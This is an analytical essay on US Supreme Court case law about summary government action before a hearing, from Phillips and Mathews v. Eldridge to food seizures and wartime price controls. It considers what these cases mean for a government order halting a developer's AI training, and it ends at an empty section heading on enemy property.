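# US case law on summary government action before a hearing, and what it means for an order halting AI training

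## What due process requires before the government takes property

Due process is the guarantee in the United States Constitution that the government will not take a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure. Fair procedure usually includes a hearing before the government acts, where officials explain what they propose to do and why, and listen to the answer. For more than a century, however, the Supreme Court has let some officials act first. Health inspectors have destroyed food and mine inspectors have stopped mining, and the owners could object only afterwards. This is called summary action, meaning a seizure, suspension or stop order that takes effect before the affected party has had a hearing. A government order that a developer stop training an AI model at once (a halt order, for short) would also be summary action, and a court would judge it by the rules developed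 in cases about food, taxes and mines.

### Two clauses and an ordinary rule

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause bars the federal government from depriving any person "of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies nearly the same words to the states. The Supreme Court reads the two clauses as imposing the same procedural limits, according to *Fifth Amendment* (2022) in the Constitution Annotated, a legal treatise that the Library of Congress prepares for Congress. Because the limits are the same and corporations count as persons under both clauses, a case about a state university's police officer can bear on what a federal agency may do to a company.

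The government must ordinarily give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it deprives someone of property. This rule covers decisions about particular people. It doesn't entitle anyone to a hearing before a legislature passes a law or an agency issues a regulation of general application, even if the result causes them large losses. The rule would probably cover an order naming one company's training run, but not a federal cap on the computing power that any developer may use.

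### The questions a court asks

A court hearing a due process complaint first asks whether the person has a protected interest. If not, the clause does not apply and the case ends, however unfairly officials behaved. The Constitution Annotated's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022) draws this from *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a state university declined to rehire a teacher after his one-year contract ended. The Court wrote that where a protected interest is at stake, "the right to some kind of prior hearing is paramount". Roth, the teacher, had no such interest because nothing in his contract or state law entitled him to a second year.

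Under due process, property includes land and goods. Since the 1960s and 1970s it has also included entitlements, which are benefits that a person has good reason to expect will continue because of a law or government policy. Liberty includes freedom from confinement and the freedom to follow a lawful trade. An official label can also deprive a person of liberty, but only if it does more than embarrass them. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Court struck down a scheme that let officials label people excessive drinkers without a hearing, and so bar them from places that served alcohol. Five years later, in *Paul v. Davis*, it rejected the claim of a man whose photograph the police had put on a list of "active shoplifters" for local merchants. The list hurt his reputation but did not take away any right he had under state law.

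Next the court asks whether there was a deprivation. Temporarily suspending a protected interest counts, even if the owner later gets everything back. The brevity of the interruption matters only at the last step, when the court decides what procedure was due and when.

A "hearing" can mean anything from an exchange of letters to something close to a trial. *Bell v. Burson* (1971) requires a hearing before a state revokes a driver's license after an accident, but that hearing need only address whether there is probable cause to think the driver was at fault. *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974) upheld a two-step system for dismissing federal employees. Employees received notice, a copy of the charge and a chance to reply before dismissal, then a full evidentiary hearing afterward. Much of the law on summary action concerns how little the first step may include and whether officials may ever skip it.

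### The older rule for property: Phillips

For much of the twentieth century, the U.S. Supreme Court started from a position more favorable to the government than the ordinary rule suggests. The case usually cited for this is *Phillips v. Comm'r* (1931), a tax case involving the Commissioner of Internal Revenue, who heads the federal tax agency.

In 1919 the Coombe Garment Company of Pennsylvania distributed all its assets to its stockholders and dissolved. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue then found that the company owed more tax for 1918 and 1919, of which $9,306.36 remained unpaid. I. L. Phillips had owned a quarter of the stock and received $17,139.61. Under a 1926 statute, the Commissioner sought to collect the whole balance from Phillips alone, through the summary procedure used against ordinary taxpayers. Before 1926 the government would have had to sue. Phillips's executors argued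 that courts had always decided such liability, and that the statute denied due process by letting an official decide it first.

Justice Louis Brandeis rejected the objection for the Court, writing that "property rights must yield provisionally to governmental need." Where only property is at stake, he reasoned, postponing the judicial inquiry does not deny due process as long as the eventual judicial determination is adequate. He gave examples of the government acting first: health officials may destroy dangerous goods without notice, and the government may seize property in wartime or take land by eminent domain before anyone has set the price. He distinguished property from life and liberty, for which the writ of habeas corpus (a court order to bring a detained person before a judge) gives a prompt remedy.

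The later review had to be adequate, and Brandeis described the options the law provided. A stockholder in Phillips's position could pay and sue for a refund, or he could petition the Board of Tax Appeals within sixty days of the notice. The Board was an independent tribunal that would hear the case afresh under courtroom rules of evidence, and the Commissioner had to prove that the stockholder was liable for the company's debt. An appeals court could review the Board's decision, but the stockholder had to post a bond to delay collection during that review.

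These details narrow the case a good deal. Taxpayers could normally go to the Board before paying, and Phillips's executors did. They had a full hearing before an independent body while they still held the money, and the statute postponed only a court's decision. A taxpayer who paid first and sued later fits the rule better, but tax is an unusual field. The Court had upheld summary tax collection since the 1850s, and the Constitution Annotated notes that courts are more likely to uphold a procedure with a long history. The government could cite the language of *Phillips* to defend a new kind of summary order, but the order would lack that history.

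Courts nevertheless quoted *Phillips* widely. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that, for property alone, due process is satisfied by a hearing and a judicial determination "at some stage". The Court was still quoting *Phillips* as the usual rule in 1981. But by then it had also decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, and *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), which treated seizure before a hearing as the exception and listed the conditions for it. Courts needed a way to tell which cases required a prior hearing.

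### Mathews v. Eldridge

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplies the modern due process test for civil cases. Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in June 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 the state agency monitoring his case sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he was no better. The agency got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively decided his disability had ended in May. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. In July the Social Security Administration told him that payments would stop after that month.

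He could have asked for reconsideration and later for an evidentiary hearing before an administrative law judge, with witnesses and oral argument. Instead he sued to have his benefits restored until such a hearing took place. Two lower courts agreed, relying on *Goldberg*. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two, holding that the Constitution did not require an evidentiary hearing before the payments stopped.

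The government had conceded that the benefits were property, so the whole dispute was about timing. Justice Lewis Powell, for the majority, wrote that due process requires a chance to be heard at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner, and that what this demands generally depends on three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk of an erroneous deprivation under the existing procedures, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
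3. the government's interest, including the function involved and the money and administrative effort that the extra procedure would cost.

An erroneous deprivation is one that a full hearing would have shown to be unjustified. The three factors together are the Mathews test.

Powell reasoned that a recipient who won in the end would get full back payments, so the private interest at stake was only uninterrupted income. He acknowledged that the wait between cutoff and a decision after a hearing exceeded a year and that the typical disabled worker's family had little money. But disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, and a family that fell below subsistence could turn to other aid. The private interest therefore weighed less than it had in *Goldberg*.

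The second factor, the risk of error, depended on the kind of question officials had to answer. Whether someone can still work is mostly a medical question, which doctors document in written reports with X-rays and test results, so a live hearing adds less than it would in a dispute over whether a witness is lying. The recipient's representative could see the whole file, and the recipient could respond in writing before benefits stopped. Groups supporting Eldridge cited how often officials later reversed decisions, but the rate depended heavily on which cases were counted. Among people who appealed after reconsideration, 58.6% won. Across all denials, the reversal rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding reversals at reconsideration, which took a median of two months. Powell called such statistics relevant but not controlling, and wrote that the risk of error is to be judged over "the generality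 of cases, not the rare exceptions".

If benefits continued until a prior hearing was over, nearly everyone facing a cutoff would ask for one, and the government would recover little from those who lost. The unrecovered money might reduce what deserving claimants receive. Powell added that cost alone does not decide the matter, and that courts should give substantial weight to program officials' good-faith judgment that their procedures are fair.

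Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought the majority was speculating about hardship. He noted that after the payments stopped, a lender foreclosed on the Eldridges' home and creditors repossessed their furniture, so that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Back pay a year later does not undo those losses. The majority's answer, in effect, is that procedure has to suit recipients as a class rather than Eldridge alone.

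### Why the test is a weighing

The three factors can be read as an inequality. Let *L* be the loss from an erroneous deprivation, *p* the chance of error under the present procedure, *q* the chance of error with an added safeguard, and *C* the safeguard's cost. On this reading, the government must provide the safeguard when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. Powell came close to this when he wrote that at some point the cost of an additional safeguard may outweigh its benefit.

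The Court did not decide *Mathews* by applying the inequality, and could not have. It put no figure on *L*, had several possible values for *p* and declined to pick one, and had no measurement of *q*. The parties' estimates of *C* varied widely, and Powell said only that the cost "would not be insubstantial". The inequality also has no term for deference to the officials' judgment. Under *Mathews*, a judge asks whether the person's position is more like that of the welfare recipient in *Goldberg* or the employee in *Arnett*, and whether the disputed fact is the kind that a document can settle. Two careful judges can disagree on these questions, as Powell and Brennan did.

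The amount of process required before the government acts also varies. Eldridge lost, but he had notice, reasons and a chance to reply in writing before his benefits ended. *Mathews* therefore gives only limited support to an official who wants to act without warning. To justify that, the third factor has to include something stronger than the expense of hearings. In the cases on summary action, it is usually exigency, an urgency that leaves no time for a prior hearing.

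An earlier part of the opinion, on whether Eldridge could sue before using up his appeals within the agency, bears on the private interest. Powell wrote there that a claim to a prior hearing rests on the proposition that a later hearing cannot give full relief. Someone who wants to be heard first therefore has to identify a loss that winning later would not repair.

### Objections that are not about procedure

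A person subject to a summary order will usually raise several objections at once, and courts decide them separately. In *Phillips* the executors also argued that the statute gave federal taxing power to the states and taxed people unevenly from state to state, and Brandeis rejected both arguments without returning to the question of a hearing. In *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944), a wartime rent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that rent limits were not a "taking" of the landlord's property even if they lowered its value, and that judicial review after the limits took effect was enough for due process. Only a special appeals court could decide whether a particular rent order was valid under the statute.

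The result of a successful challenge also depends on its legal basis. An agency has only the powers Congress has given it, so an order without statutory authority is invalid even if the agency held a proper hearing first. A due process victory usually gets the challenger only a hearing, after which the agency may lawfully reach the same result. A First Amendment objection concerns the government's reason for acting or the speech its order suppresses. If officials stopped a company's work to punish it for its opinions, a prior hearing would not cure the violation.

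The Fifth Amendment's takings clause, which is separate from its due process clause, requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The government can pay after the taking, as it does when it takes land by eminent domain, so an owner who wins on this ground normally gets money while the government's action stands. This may be the least useful of these victories for a company that wants to resume its work.

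## Spoiled poultry and misbranded vitamins: the public-health seizures

Brandeis's example in *Phillips* of health officials destroying dangerous goods was not controversial by 1931. The U.S. Supreme Court had settled the point in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), a dispute over 47 barrels of poultry. The Court ruled against the owner's side even though that side had a good argument that there was no hurry.

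### The barrels and the warehouse

The North American Cold Storage Company stored other people's food in a refrigerated warehouse. About $20,000 worth arrived on an average day, about as much left, and the warehouse usually held around $2 million worth. On or about October 2, 1906, the company received 47 barrels of poultry from a wholesale dealer. City health officials came on October 2, said the poultry was putrid or otherwise unsafe to eat, and demanded it so they could destroy it.

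They were acting under section 1161 of Chicago's municipal code, which required anyone storing food for sale to keep it wholesome. It also required inspectors to enter at any time of day and "forthwith seize, condemn and destroy" any putrid, decayed, poisoned or infected food they found. It did not provide for notice to the owner or the warehouse, or for a hearing.

The company refused to hand over the barrels, arguing that the section violated the Fourteenth Amendment. The officials then closed the warehouse. They announced that nobody could bring goods in or take goods out until the company complied, and that they would arrest anyone who tried. The company sued for an injunction against both the destruction and the closure.

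The city responded with a demurrer, a pleading that accepts the plaintiff's facts for the sake of argument and contends that they don't entitle the plaintiff to win. The trial court dismissed the suit, so no judge or jury ever examined the poultry. The Supreme Court therefore had to decide whether the ordinance was valid even if, as the company claimed, the poultry was sound and would stay sound in storage for three months.

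Justice Rufus Peckham, writing for the Court, said the closure "would seem to have been arbitrary and wholly indefensible." The remark is not a holding, because the company's lawyer wanted a ruling on the ordinance itself and had told the Court he would lay no stress on that part of the complaint. But because of it, the case does not support closing a whole business to get at one suspect item. How much that matters for a halt order will depend on how much of a developer's work the order stops.

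### Why frozen food did not have to wait

The company's lawyer did not deny that the city could destroy rotten food, but he argued that cold storage removed any reason to do it before a hearing. He said the barrels could stay where they were, unchanged, while the city gave notice and someone neutral inspected the contents.

Peckham's answer was partly practical. If the barrels stayed in the warehouse, the city would probably have to post a guard to stop anyone removing them, which would cost money and might not work, and the hearing might drag on indefinitely. The worry about delay was reasonable, since this lawsuit took twenty-six months to reach a decision and the company itself said the poultry would keep for only three. Still, he did not discuss the obvious middle course, in which inspectors take the barrels into the city's own cold storage, hold a short hearing and then destroy them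 if the city wins. Because seizure alone protects anyone who might have eaten the poultry, destroying it at once saves the city only the cost of keeping it.

His main answer was that the legislature decides what counts as an emergency. To justify destroying unfit food, he wrote, the emergency need only be one that would "fairly appeal to the reasonable discretion of the legislature", and courts would not review the legislature's decision. The Court therefore asked whether lawmakers could reasonably think that bad food in general could not wait, not whether these particular barrels could. Powell reasoned similarly in *Mathews* when he judged the risk of error over the generality of cases. The drawback is that a rule made for the whole class also governs cases where nobody needed to hurry. Chicago's council had at least not overlooked such cases, because section 1161 named cold storage houses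 among the places it covered.

At its broadest, Peckham's reasoning would let a legislature eliminate prior hearings whenever it could reasonably think them inconvenient. But he was writing about unfit food, and the Court later cited the case for the narrower proposition that officials may act summarily to protect the public from contaminated food.

The company also argued that decayed poultry still has value for purposes other than eating. Peckham called that value merely incidental and wrote that it did not protect food kept for sale as food. Justice David Brewer dissented without giving reasons.

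### A lawsuit in place of a hearing

The decision rests on the owner's right to sue afterwards. Peckham wrote that the health officers' finding was "not in any way binding" on the owner. If officials destroyed the poultry, the owner could sue them for its value, and they would be liable unless they persuaded a jury that it had been unfit to eat, even if they had honestly believed it was.

He took this from older cases in which officials had destroyed property as a nuisance. In *Lawton v. Steele* (1894), a New York officer had destroyed fishing nets under a statute that declared such nets a nuisance and barred suits over their destruction. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but understood the bar to protect an officer only if the nets really were illegal. In *Miller v. Horton*, a Massachusetts case, a board of health had ordered a horse killed because it supposedly had glanders, a contagious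 disease. The court assumed that a legislature could authorize the killing without a hearing, but not that it could make the owner bear the loss without one. Either the statute had to provide for payment, or the people who carried it out had to "proceed at their peril". In a case about dams in Yonkers, a New York court reasoned that a board of health should not have the last word because its members held "ephemeral positions" and were often uneducated and unsuited to judging.

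This is a better substitute for a prior hearing than it may first appear. A jury decides the case rather than an official from the same department, and the officials carry the burden of proof. Because they would have to pay for a mistake, they have a reason to look carefully before destroying anything, which is much of what a prior hearing is for.

The company's lawyer pointed out that destroying the poultry would destroy the evidence of its condition, so a suit against the officers would fail. Peckham replied only that the officers would bear the burden of proof. That helps the owner less than it seems to, because the inspectors would testify about what they saw and smelled, and the owner would have little to offer in response except an account of the poultry's condition when it went into storage. Requiring inspectors to keep a sample would have met most of the objection, but the Court did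 not require it.

The remedy also works best for things with a market price, such as a barrel of poultry, which money can replace almost exactly. It is much harder to price the customers a dealer loses after inspectors condemn its stock, and harder still to price a delay that lets a competitor get ahead.

In 1908 the owner sued the inspector personally, which was a realistic way to recover the value of 47 barrels but would not have been for two million dollars' worth of food. Since the Westfall Act of 1988, a person injured by a federal employee's wrongful act on the job must generally sue the United States instead, and under the Federal Tort Claims Act the United States remains immune for many discretionary decisions. A federal official who orders a seizure on reasonable but mistaken grounds therefore no longer faces the personal liability the Massachusetts court had in mind, and the owner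 may have nobody to collect from. In that case, a central part of Peckham's reasoning does not apply.

### Nutrilite

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950) concerned Nutrilite, a product that nobody thought was dangerous. It was a capsule of concentrated alfalfa, watercress and parsley with added vitamins, packaged with mineral tablets. Mytinger & Casselberry, a California company, sold it nationwide through more than 5,000 distributors, many of whom used a booklet called *How to Get Well and Stay Well*. According to the 1947 edition, Nutrilite had "cured or greatly helped" about fifty complaints, including asthma, deafness, lack of ambition, and both high and low blood pressure.

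Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product with misleading labeling is misbranded, and the government can seize it by filing a libel, a civil suit against the goods themselves. Congress normally allowed only one such suit at a time over the same alleged misbranding. It lifted the limit if the head of the Federal Security Agency, then the parent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had probable cause (reasonable grounds, short of proof) to believe that the product was dangerous to health, that its labeling was fraudulent, or that its labeling would materially mislead buyers, to their injury or damage. The agency head could decide this "from facts found, without hearing".

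In July 1947 the FDA gave the company a hearing about possible criminal charges, and the company rewrote the booklet. The new edition, in use from January 1948, dropped the direct claims of cure but included case histories of people whom Nutrilite had supposedly relieved of diabetes and other conditions. In September 1948 an FDA official found probable cause to think it misleading, and on October 6 the government seized some packages in Belleville, New Jersey. When the company learned which pages were at issue, it telegraphed its leading agents to cut them out, and its lawyer wrote to ask the FDA to raise any future objections by letter. A week after the lawyer wrote, the government made a second seizure, in New York. FDA officials then made the same probable-cause finding about the shortened booklet, and later about a version with six new pages. The government made eleven seizures in all,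 by the Supreme Court's count, and by early January they had reached Nebraska, Washington State, Minnesota, Florida and Illinois.

The company sued on December 30, 1948. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Suit for injunction to restrain prosecution of pending seizures*, an official notice of the case, a judge ruled in January that FDA officials could not make the probable-cause finding on the agency head's behalf. Within days the acting head made the findings himself. He had twice refused the company's request to be heard first. In March the company amended its complaint to challenge the statute itself, and a judge temporarily barred further seizures. Because the company now sought to enjoin an act of Congress, a special three-judge court took over the case and held a trial that October.

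### What the three judges found

In *Mytinger & Casselberry v. Ewing* (1949), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia devoted most of its opinion to forty-three findings of fact, which are highly critical of the government. The official who authorized the first round of seizures had not read the whole booklet. He and his colleagues relied on written findings by an FDA doctor who had worked from excerpts and later, in a deposition, repudiated parts of those findings. The government made further seizures even after seeing an FDA survey that indicated customers did not take Nutrilite as a cure. An internal memorandum set out a plan to "keep the pressure" on the company through repeated seizures. The judges found that there was never an emergency and that the government had never suggested there was one.

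They also found that none of the three editions was misleading in any respect. That finding is harder to accept, at least for the edition with the case histories, but the findings about the officials' conduct do not depend on it.

According to the findings, the government had seized Nutrilite worth $6,822.17, but the company lost about $100,000 in sales each month from the first seizure until it sued a little under three months later. Those lost sales totaled roughly forty times the value of the seized goods. Distributors became alarmed, and some resigned. The FDA had also asked state and local health authorities to embargo the product, with much the same effect. Even if the company won every case, it would get back only vitamins it could no longer sell, and officials admitted that no law allowed them to pay for its other losses.

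The three judges held unconstitutional the part of the multiple-seizure provision that covered merely misleading labels, and permanently barred the government from using that part against the company. The government could still make repeated seizures without a hearing when a product was dangerous to health or its labeling was fraudulent.

### Douglas's reasons

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in May 1950. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that a finding of probable cause had no effect by itself. It only allowed the agency to recommend lawsuits, and the Attorney General could decline to bring them. Once the government filed, the owner could get a full hearing in court, with a jury if either side asked for one, and that hearing satisfied due process.

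Douglas conceded that repeated seizures could do irreparable damage to a business, but he thought litigation in general could do the same. A grand jury indicts people without hearing from them, and the indictment can damage a reputation and lead to arrest before any trial. He reasoned that if the Constitution allows this, it does not require a hearing before the government files a suit that affects only property.

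The comparison to a grand jury is weaker than it looks, because grand jurors are private citizens, whereas the officials who wanted these seizures also made the finding that permitted them. One finding about a booklet could also support as many seizures as the Attorney General was willing to file, while an indictment starts only one prosecution. The Attorney General may not have been much of an independent check either, since the FDA had copied the booklets in bulk for federal prosecutors to speed up the seizures.

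Douglas's argument was stronger when he explained why Congress wanted repeated seizures. A company with thousands of distributors can go on selling almost everywhere while the government litigates over one shipment in New Jersey. If a judge could suspend the other seizures until the end of a trial, buyers would lose the quick protection that Congress meant them to have, and the same would be true in cases about dangerous products. Congress had weighed the risk to the public against the seller's temporary loss and chosen to allow quick seizures.

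Douglas rejected the three judges' distinction for harmless products. The government had long destroyed property to protect public health, and he saw no constitutional reason why Congress could not extend that practice to protect consumers. Harmless goods could still injure the public, he wrote, if people bought them as "panaceas for man's ills". Someone with diabetes who trusts a food supplement, for example, may put off treatment. He left it to Congress to weigh the dangers of bad labels against those of bad food.

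### The dissents

Justice Robert Jackson assumed that the statute was valid as written. In modern terms, he thought the company's facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid in all or nearly all its applications, should fail. He asked whether officials had used a valid law to deny this company due process. He noted that the majority had not criticized any of the forty-three findings, which described a campaign of lawsuits intended to injure the company before a court could try any of them. He also did not think it frivolous to argue that officials may not use the statute "to destroy a business before it can be heard".

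Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the majority that Congress could give officials unreviewable discretion to start multiple suits, even over harmless products. But he thought the courts remained open to anyone who could prove that officials had gone beyond "the broadest bounds of fair discretion". Although he expected such challenges to be rare and unlikely to succeed, he could not answer Jackson's argument, so he joined him in dissent.

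Douglas did not reply to either of them on the evidence of harassment, which leaves the case ambiguous as a precedent. A government lawyer can fairly say that the Court reversed an injunction based partly on findings of bad faith, so those findings cannot have been enough to sustain it. A company can answer that the majority treated the case as a question about the statute and the lower court's power to review probable cause, and never decided what happens when officials use summary power to do damage. The company's reading seems more natural, but it depends on Jackson's complaint, which he made in dissent.

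### How much further Ewing went

In *Cold Storage*, the suspect poultry was itself the danger. Destroying it ended the risk, and someone might have eaten it if it had been left alone. In *Ewing*, the capsules were safe, and the government objected to pages that the company had already begun cutting out of a booklet. A letter might have achieved as much as the second seizure did. The matter was hardly urgent either, because the company had been using the 1948 edition for about nine months before the first seizure.

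The two cases also differ in what a wrongly treated owner could recover. Peckham's approval depended on the owner being able to sue officials for any good food they had destroyed. Nutrilite's seller could bring no such suit, and most of its loss went beyond the goods the government had seized. Douglas cited the old practice of destroying property to protect public health, but his opinion offered no substitute for the compensation on which Peckham had relied.

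In *Ewing*, the seizure itself began a court case. The federal government had to file a libel to seize any Nutrilite, and as the plaintiff it then had to prove its case, so the company could get before a judge without bringing its own suit. Chicago's inspectors, by contrast, could destroy the poultry and leave the owner to sue for damages. Douglas's opinion approved a power to start lawsuits and to hold goods while they were pending. It gives much less support to an agency that can stop a business by its own order and leave the owner to look for a remedy.

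The statute let an owner combine all the seizure suits into one trial, which Douglas described as the relief Congress had provided. That protection was limited because the statute called for a district in "reasonable proximity" to the owner's principal place of business, and most courts had read this to exclude the home district. In *United States v. 91 Packages, Etc* (1950), the company asked for Los Angeles, close to its offices and witnesses, and the government opposed it. Three days after arguing this in a New Jersey court, the government filed its own injunction suit against the company in Los Angeles. Chief Judge Fake combined the ten suits then before him but sent them to the Northern District of California.

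The seizure suits ended without the full hearing on which Douglas had relied. The National Library of Medicine's *Alleged misbranding of Nutrilite Food Supplement* records that they closed with consent decrees, which are settlements that a judge approves, and that the seized Nutrilite was to go to charitable institutions. The government's injunction suit also ended in a consent decree, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Action to enjoin and restrain interstate shipment of Nutrilite Food Supplement* (1951). The company caused some of the delay itself by winning orders that kept the government from pursuing most of the seizure suits between April 1949 and July 1950. It may have settled because it expected to lose at trial, or because by then it could not afford to go on.

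## Wartime price and rent controls

During the Second World War, Congress gave a single official the power to cap the prices of most goods and the rents in many cities. This was a much wider power than the Chicago inspectors and the FDA had used when they seized particular goods because they thought something was wrong with them. Sellers and landlords had to comply at once, and no court could suspend a cap while they challenged it. The Supreme Court upheld this system in two decisions on March 27, 1944, and government lawyers can cite both to argue that review may wait until after the government has acted. But the reasoning depends partly on the war and partly on how many people the controls covered.

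### The Emergency Price Control Act

Congress passed the Emergency Price Control Act in January 1942, weeks after the United States entered the war. The Act set up the Office of Price Administration under an Administrator, who could cap the price of a commodity when, in his judgment, it had risen or threatened to rise too far. The caps had to be "generally fair and equitable". Before capping rents, the Administrator had to designate areas where defense work was driving them up, recommend a limit, and give state and local authorities sixty days to act.

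According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a seller who thought a price cap unlawful had to take these steps:

1. Obey the cap from the day it took effect. Willful violation was a crime, and a violator also risked suits for triple damages.
2. File a protest with the Administrator within sixty days of the regulation, with affidavits or other written evidence. After that, a seller could raise only grounds that had arisen later.
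3. Wait for the Administrator to respond, which he had to do within thirty days of the protest or ninety days of the regulation, whichever was later. He could grant the protest, deny it, set a hearing or allow more evidence. If he denied it, he had to give his reasons and the economic data he had relied on.
4. File a complaint within thirty days of a denial with the Emergency Court of Appeals, a special court of federal judges whom the Chief Justice selected. It could set aside a regulation that was unlawful, arbitrary or capricious.
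5. Ask the Supreme Court to review the result.

The cap stayed in force during a challenge because the Emergency Court could not suspend it temporarily. Even a final judgment against a regulation took effect only after thirty days, or later if someone sought Supreme Court review. Any other court, state or federal, could decide whether the Act was constitutional, but not whether a regulation under it was valid.

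### The beef sellers

Albert Yakus was one of several New England meat dealers whom a grand jury indicted for selling beef above the wartime price cap. The Office of Price Administration had capped wholesale and retail meat prices but not livestock prices, so dealers' costs kept rising while they could not raise their prices (Greve 2019, *Yakus and the Administrative State*). Benjamin Rottenberg, whose case the Court decided together with Yakus's, faced twenty counts, according to his *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (1943). Neither man had filed a protest, and the sixty days allowed for doing so had run out before they were indicted.

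At trial, the defendants offered to prove that even the most efficient beef wholesaler would lose money under the cap. The judge excluded the evidence as irrelevant because only the Emergency Court could rule on the regulation's validity. Juries convicted the defendants, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

Chief Justice Harlan Stone, writing for the majority, began with the harm that delay would cause. He reasoned that price differences speed up inflation, and that judges would create such differences if they suspended a cap in some places and enforced it in others. Congress knew how long utility companies had dragged out litigation over their rates. Without a single route for objections, it could expect suits in eighty-five federal district courts, appeals through eleven courts of appeals, and more suits in the state courts. A later ruling for the government would not undo the inflation in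 the meantime.

Stone also thought the Act left sellers better off than they claimed. In earlier cases the Court had objected to laws that forced a utility to keep serving customers and let it test a rate only by breaking the law and risking severe penalties. The price control Act did not require anyone to sell beef, and a dealer could protest a regulation without violating it. But a firm that sold only beef at wholesale could stop selling only by going out of business. Stone's better argument was that the Administrator could suspend or change a regulation while a protest was pending, and these dealers had never asked him to. The Court would have excused them from protesting only if the procedure was incapable of giving them due process, so their challenge was in substance a facial one.

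Stone then assumed that the Administrator might refuse any relief, and still found no violation. A judge may refuse a temporary injunction even to a plaintiff who will suffer irreparable loss, and has particular reason to refuse if the injunction would harm the public in a way no bond could compensate. In his view, Congress had only made in advance a choice that judges could have made themselves. However, a judge decides one case at a time and can make an exception for a seller with a strong claim whose relief would hurt nobody, which the Act did not allow. As in *Cold Storage*, the Court let lawmakers judge urgency for the whole class.

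In the opinion's most general passage, Stone wrote that a legislature may authorize "summary action subject to later judicial review" where a compelling public interest justifies it. He cited *Phillips* on taxes, *Cold Storage* on food, and cases on the wartime seizure of property. He also cited *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), which had upheld a curfew on Americans of Japanese descent. In 1987 a federal appeals court vacated Hirabayashi's convictions because the government had withheld evidence that undercut its claim of military necessity. Judges who defer to an official's account of an emergency may therefore not learn for decades that it was wrong.

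### Roberts and Rutledge

Justice Owen Roberts dissented mainly because he thought Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the Administrator. Part of his argument also bears on the value of a later hearing, because he called the court review "a solemn farce". He counted seven purposes in the Act, including protecting schools from hardship and preventing a collapse in values after the war, and argued that almost any price would serve one of them, so a court had no standard for judging a price cap. The seller also had to submit his evidence before he saw the Administrator's data, and the Administrator could then fill the record with studies whose authors nobody could cross-examine.

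He had found reports of thirty-one decisions by the Emergency Court, which had dismissed the complaint in twenty-eight and sent three back to the Administrator, two of them for reasons unrelated to the merits of the regulation. These figures are weaker evidence than he suggested, because sellers with good objections may have won relief from the Administrator and never gone to court. But his point about standards doesn't depend on them. The Supreme Court has accepted summary action on the premise that judges can correct mistakes later, and they can't do that if the statute is so vague that almost any action complies with it.

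Justice Wiley Rutledge agreed with the majority that Congress could bar courts from suspending the caps, writing of inflation that "The lid had to go on, go on tight and stay tight." But he objected to the criminal convictions. He argued that Congress could decide which courts heard a question, but could not direct a court to punish someone under a regulation while forbidding it to ask whether the regulation was constitutional. As an example, he imagined a regulation that set a lower maximum price for merchants of one race. Under the government's broadest argument, a court would have to convict a merchant who violated it and had missed the deadline for a protest. Rutledge also thought that trying the regulation's validity in one court, on written evidence, and the violation in another broke up the jury trial that the Sixth Amendment guarantees.

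Stone replied that people often lose constitutional rights by failing to raise them in time, and that railroads and shippers had long faced prosecution for departing from official freight rates that they could challenge only before a separate commission. But he left open whether a defendant could argue that a regulation was unconstitutional on its face, and whether the government could convict someone who was diligently pursuing a protest at the time. *Yakus* therefore doesn't decide what would happen to a company that promptly challenged a stop order but also disobeyed it.

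### Mrs. Willingham's apartments

Macon, Georgia, was one of twenty-eight areas that the Administrator designated for rent control in April 1942. Starting that July, landlords there could charge no more than they had charged on April 1, 1941. If an apartment was first rented after that date, its first rent became the maximum, but the local Rent Director could lower it to what comparable housing had rented for on April 1, 1941.

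Mrs. Willingham owned three apartments, first rented out in the summer of 1941. In June 1943 the Rent Director wrote to her that he proposed to lower the rents. She sent objections and supporting affidavits, and he told her he would go ahead. Before he issued the order, she sued in a Georgia court, which temporarily blocked it. The Administrator then went to federal court to stop her suit. The judge there ruled against him, holding the rent provisions unconstitutional. He appealed directly to the U.S. Supreme Court, which reversed.

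Justice Douglas wrote the opinion, six years before *Ewing*. He reasoned that Congress could have fixed rents nationwide without hearing from any landlord, as it had in the District of Columbia, and that it kept this freedom when it let an agency set the amounts. He wrote that requiring hearings for thousands of landlords before any cap took effect might have defeated the program, or that Congress "might well have thought so." He quoted *Phillips* on postponing judicial inquiry where only property is at stake, and concluded that review after the order took effect was enough.

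Some earlier opinions had said that due process requires a hearing before an administrative order takes effect. Douglas distinguished them on two grounds: the statutes in those cases had themselves required a prior hearing, and this case involved the exigencies of war. Because he relied on the war as well as the statutes, the opinion seems to leave some room for a constitutional right to a prior hearing in peacetime.

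Mrs. Willingham also got more process than the holding suggests. Before any order existed, she received written notice of the proposed rent cut and replied with evidence. Eldridge had roughly the same process before his disability benefits stopped. A company that learned of an order to halt AI training only when it took effect could fairly argue that her case doesn't apply.

Rutledge voted against her because this time the government sought a civil injunction, not a conviction. He attached three conditions: the regulation must not be invalid on its face, the special route for objections must be constitutionally adequate, and the problem must justify closing the ordinary routes. He thought the protest procedure "approaches the limit of adequacy" even for civil purposes.

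### Enemy property after the First World War

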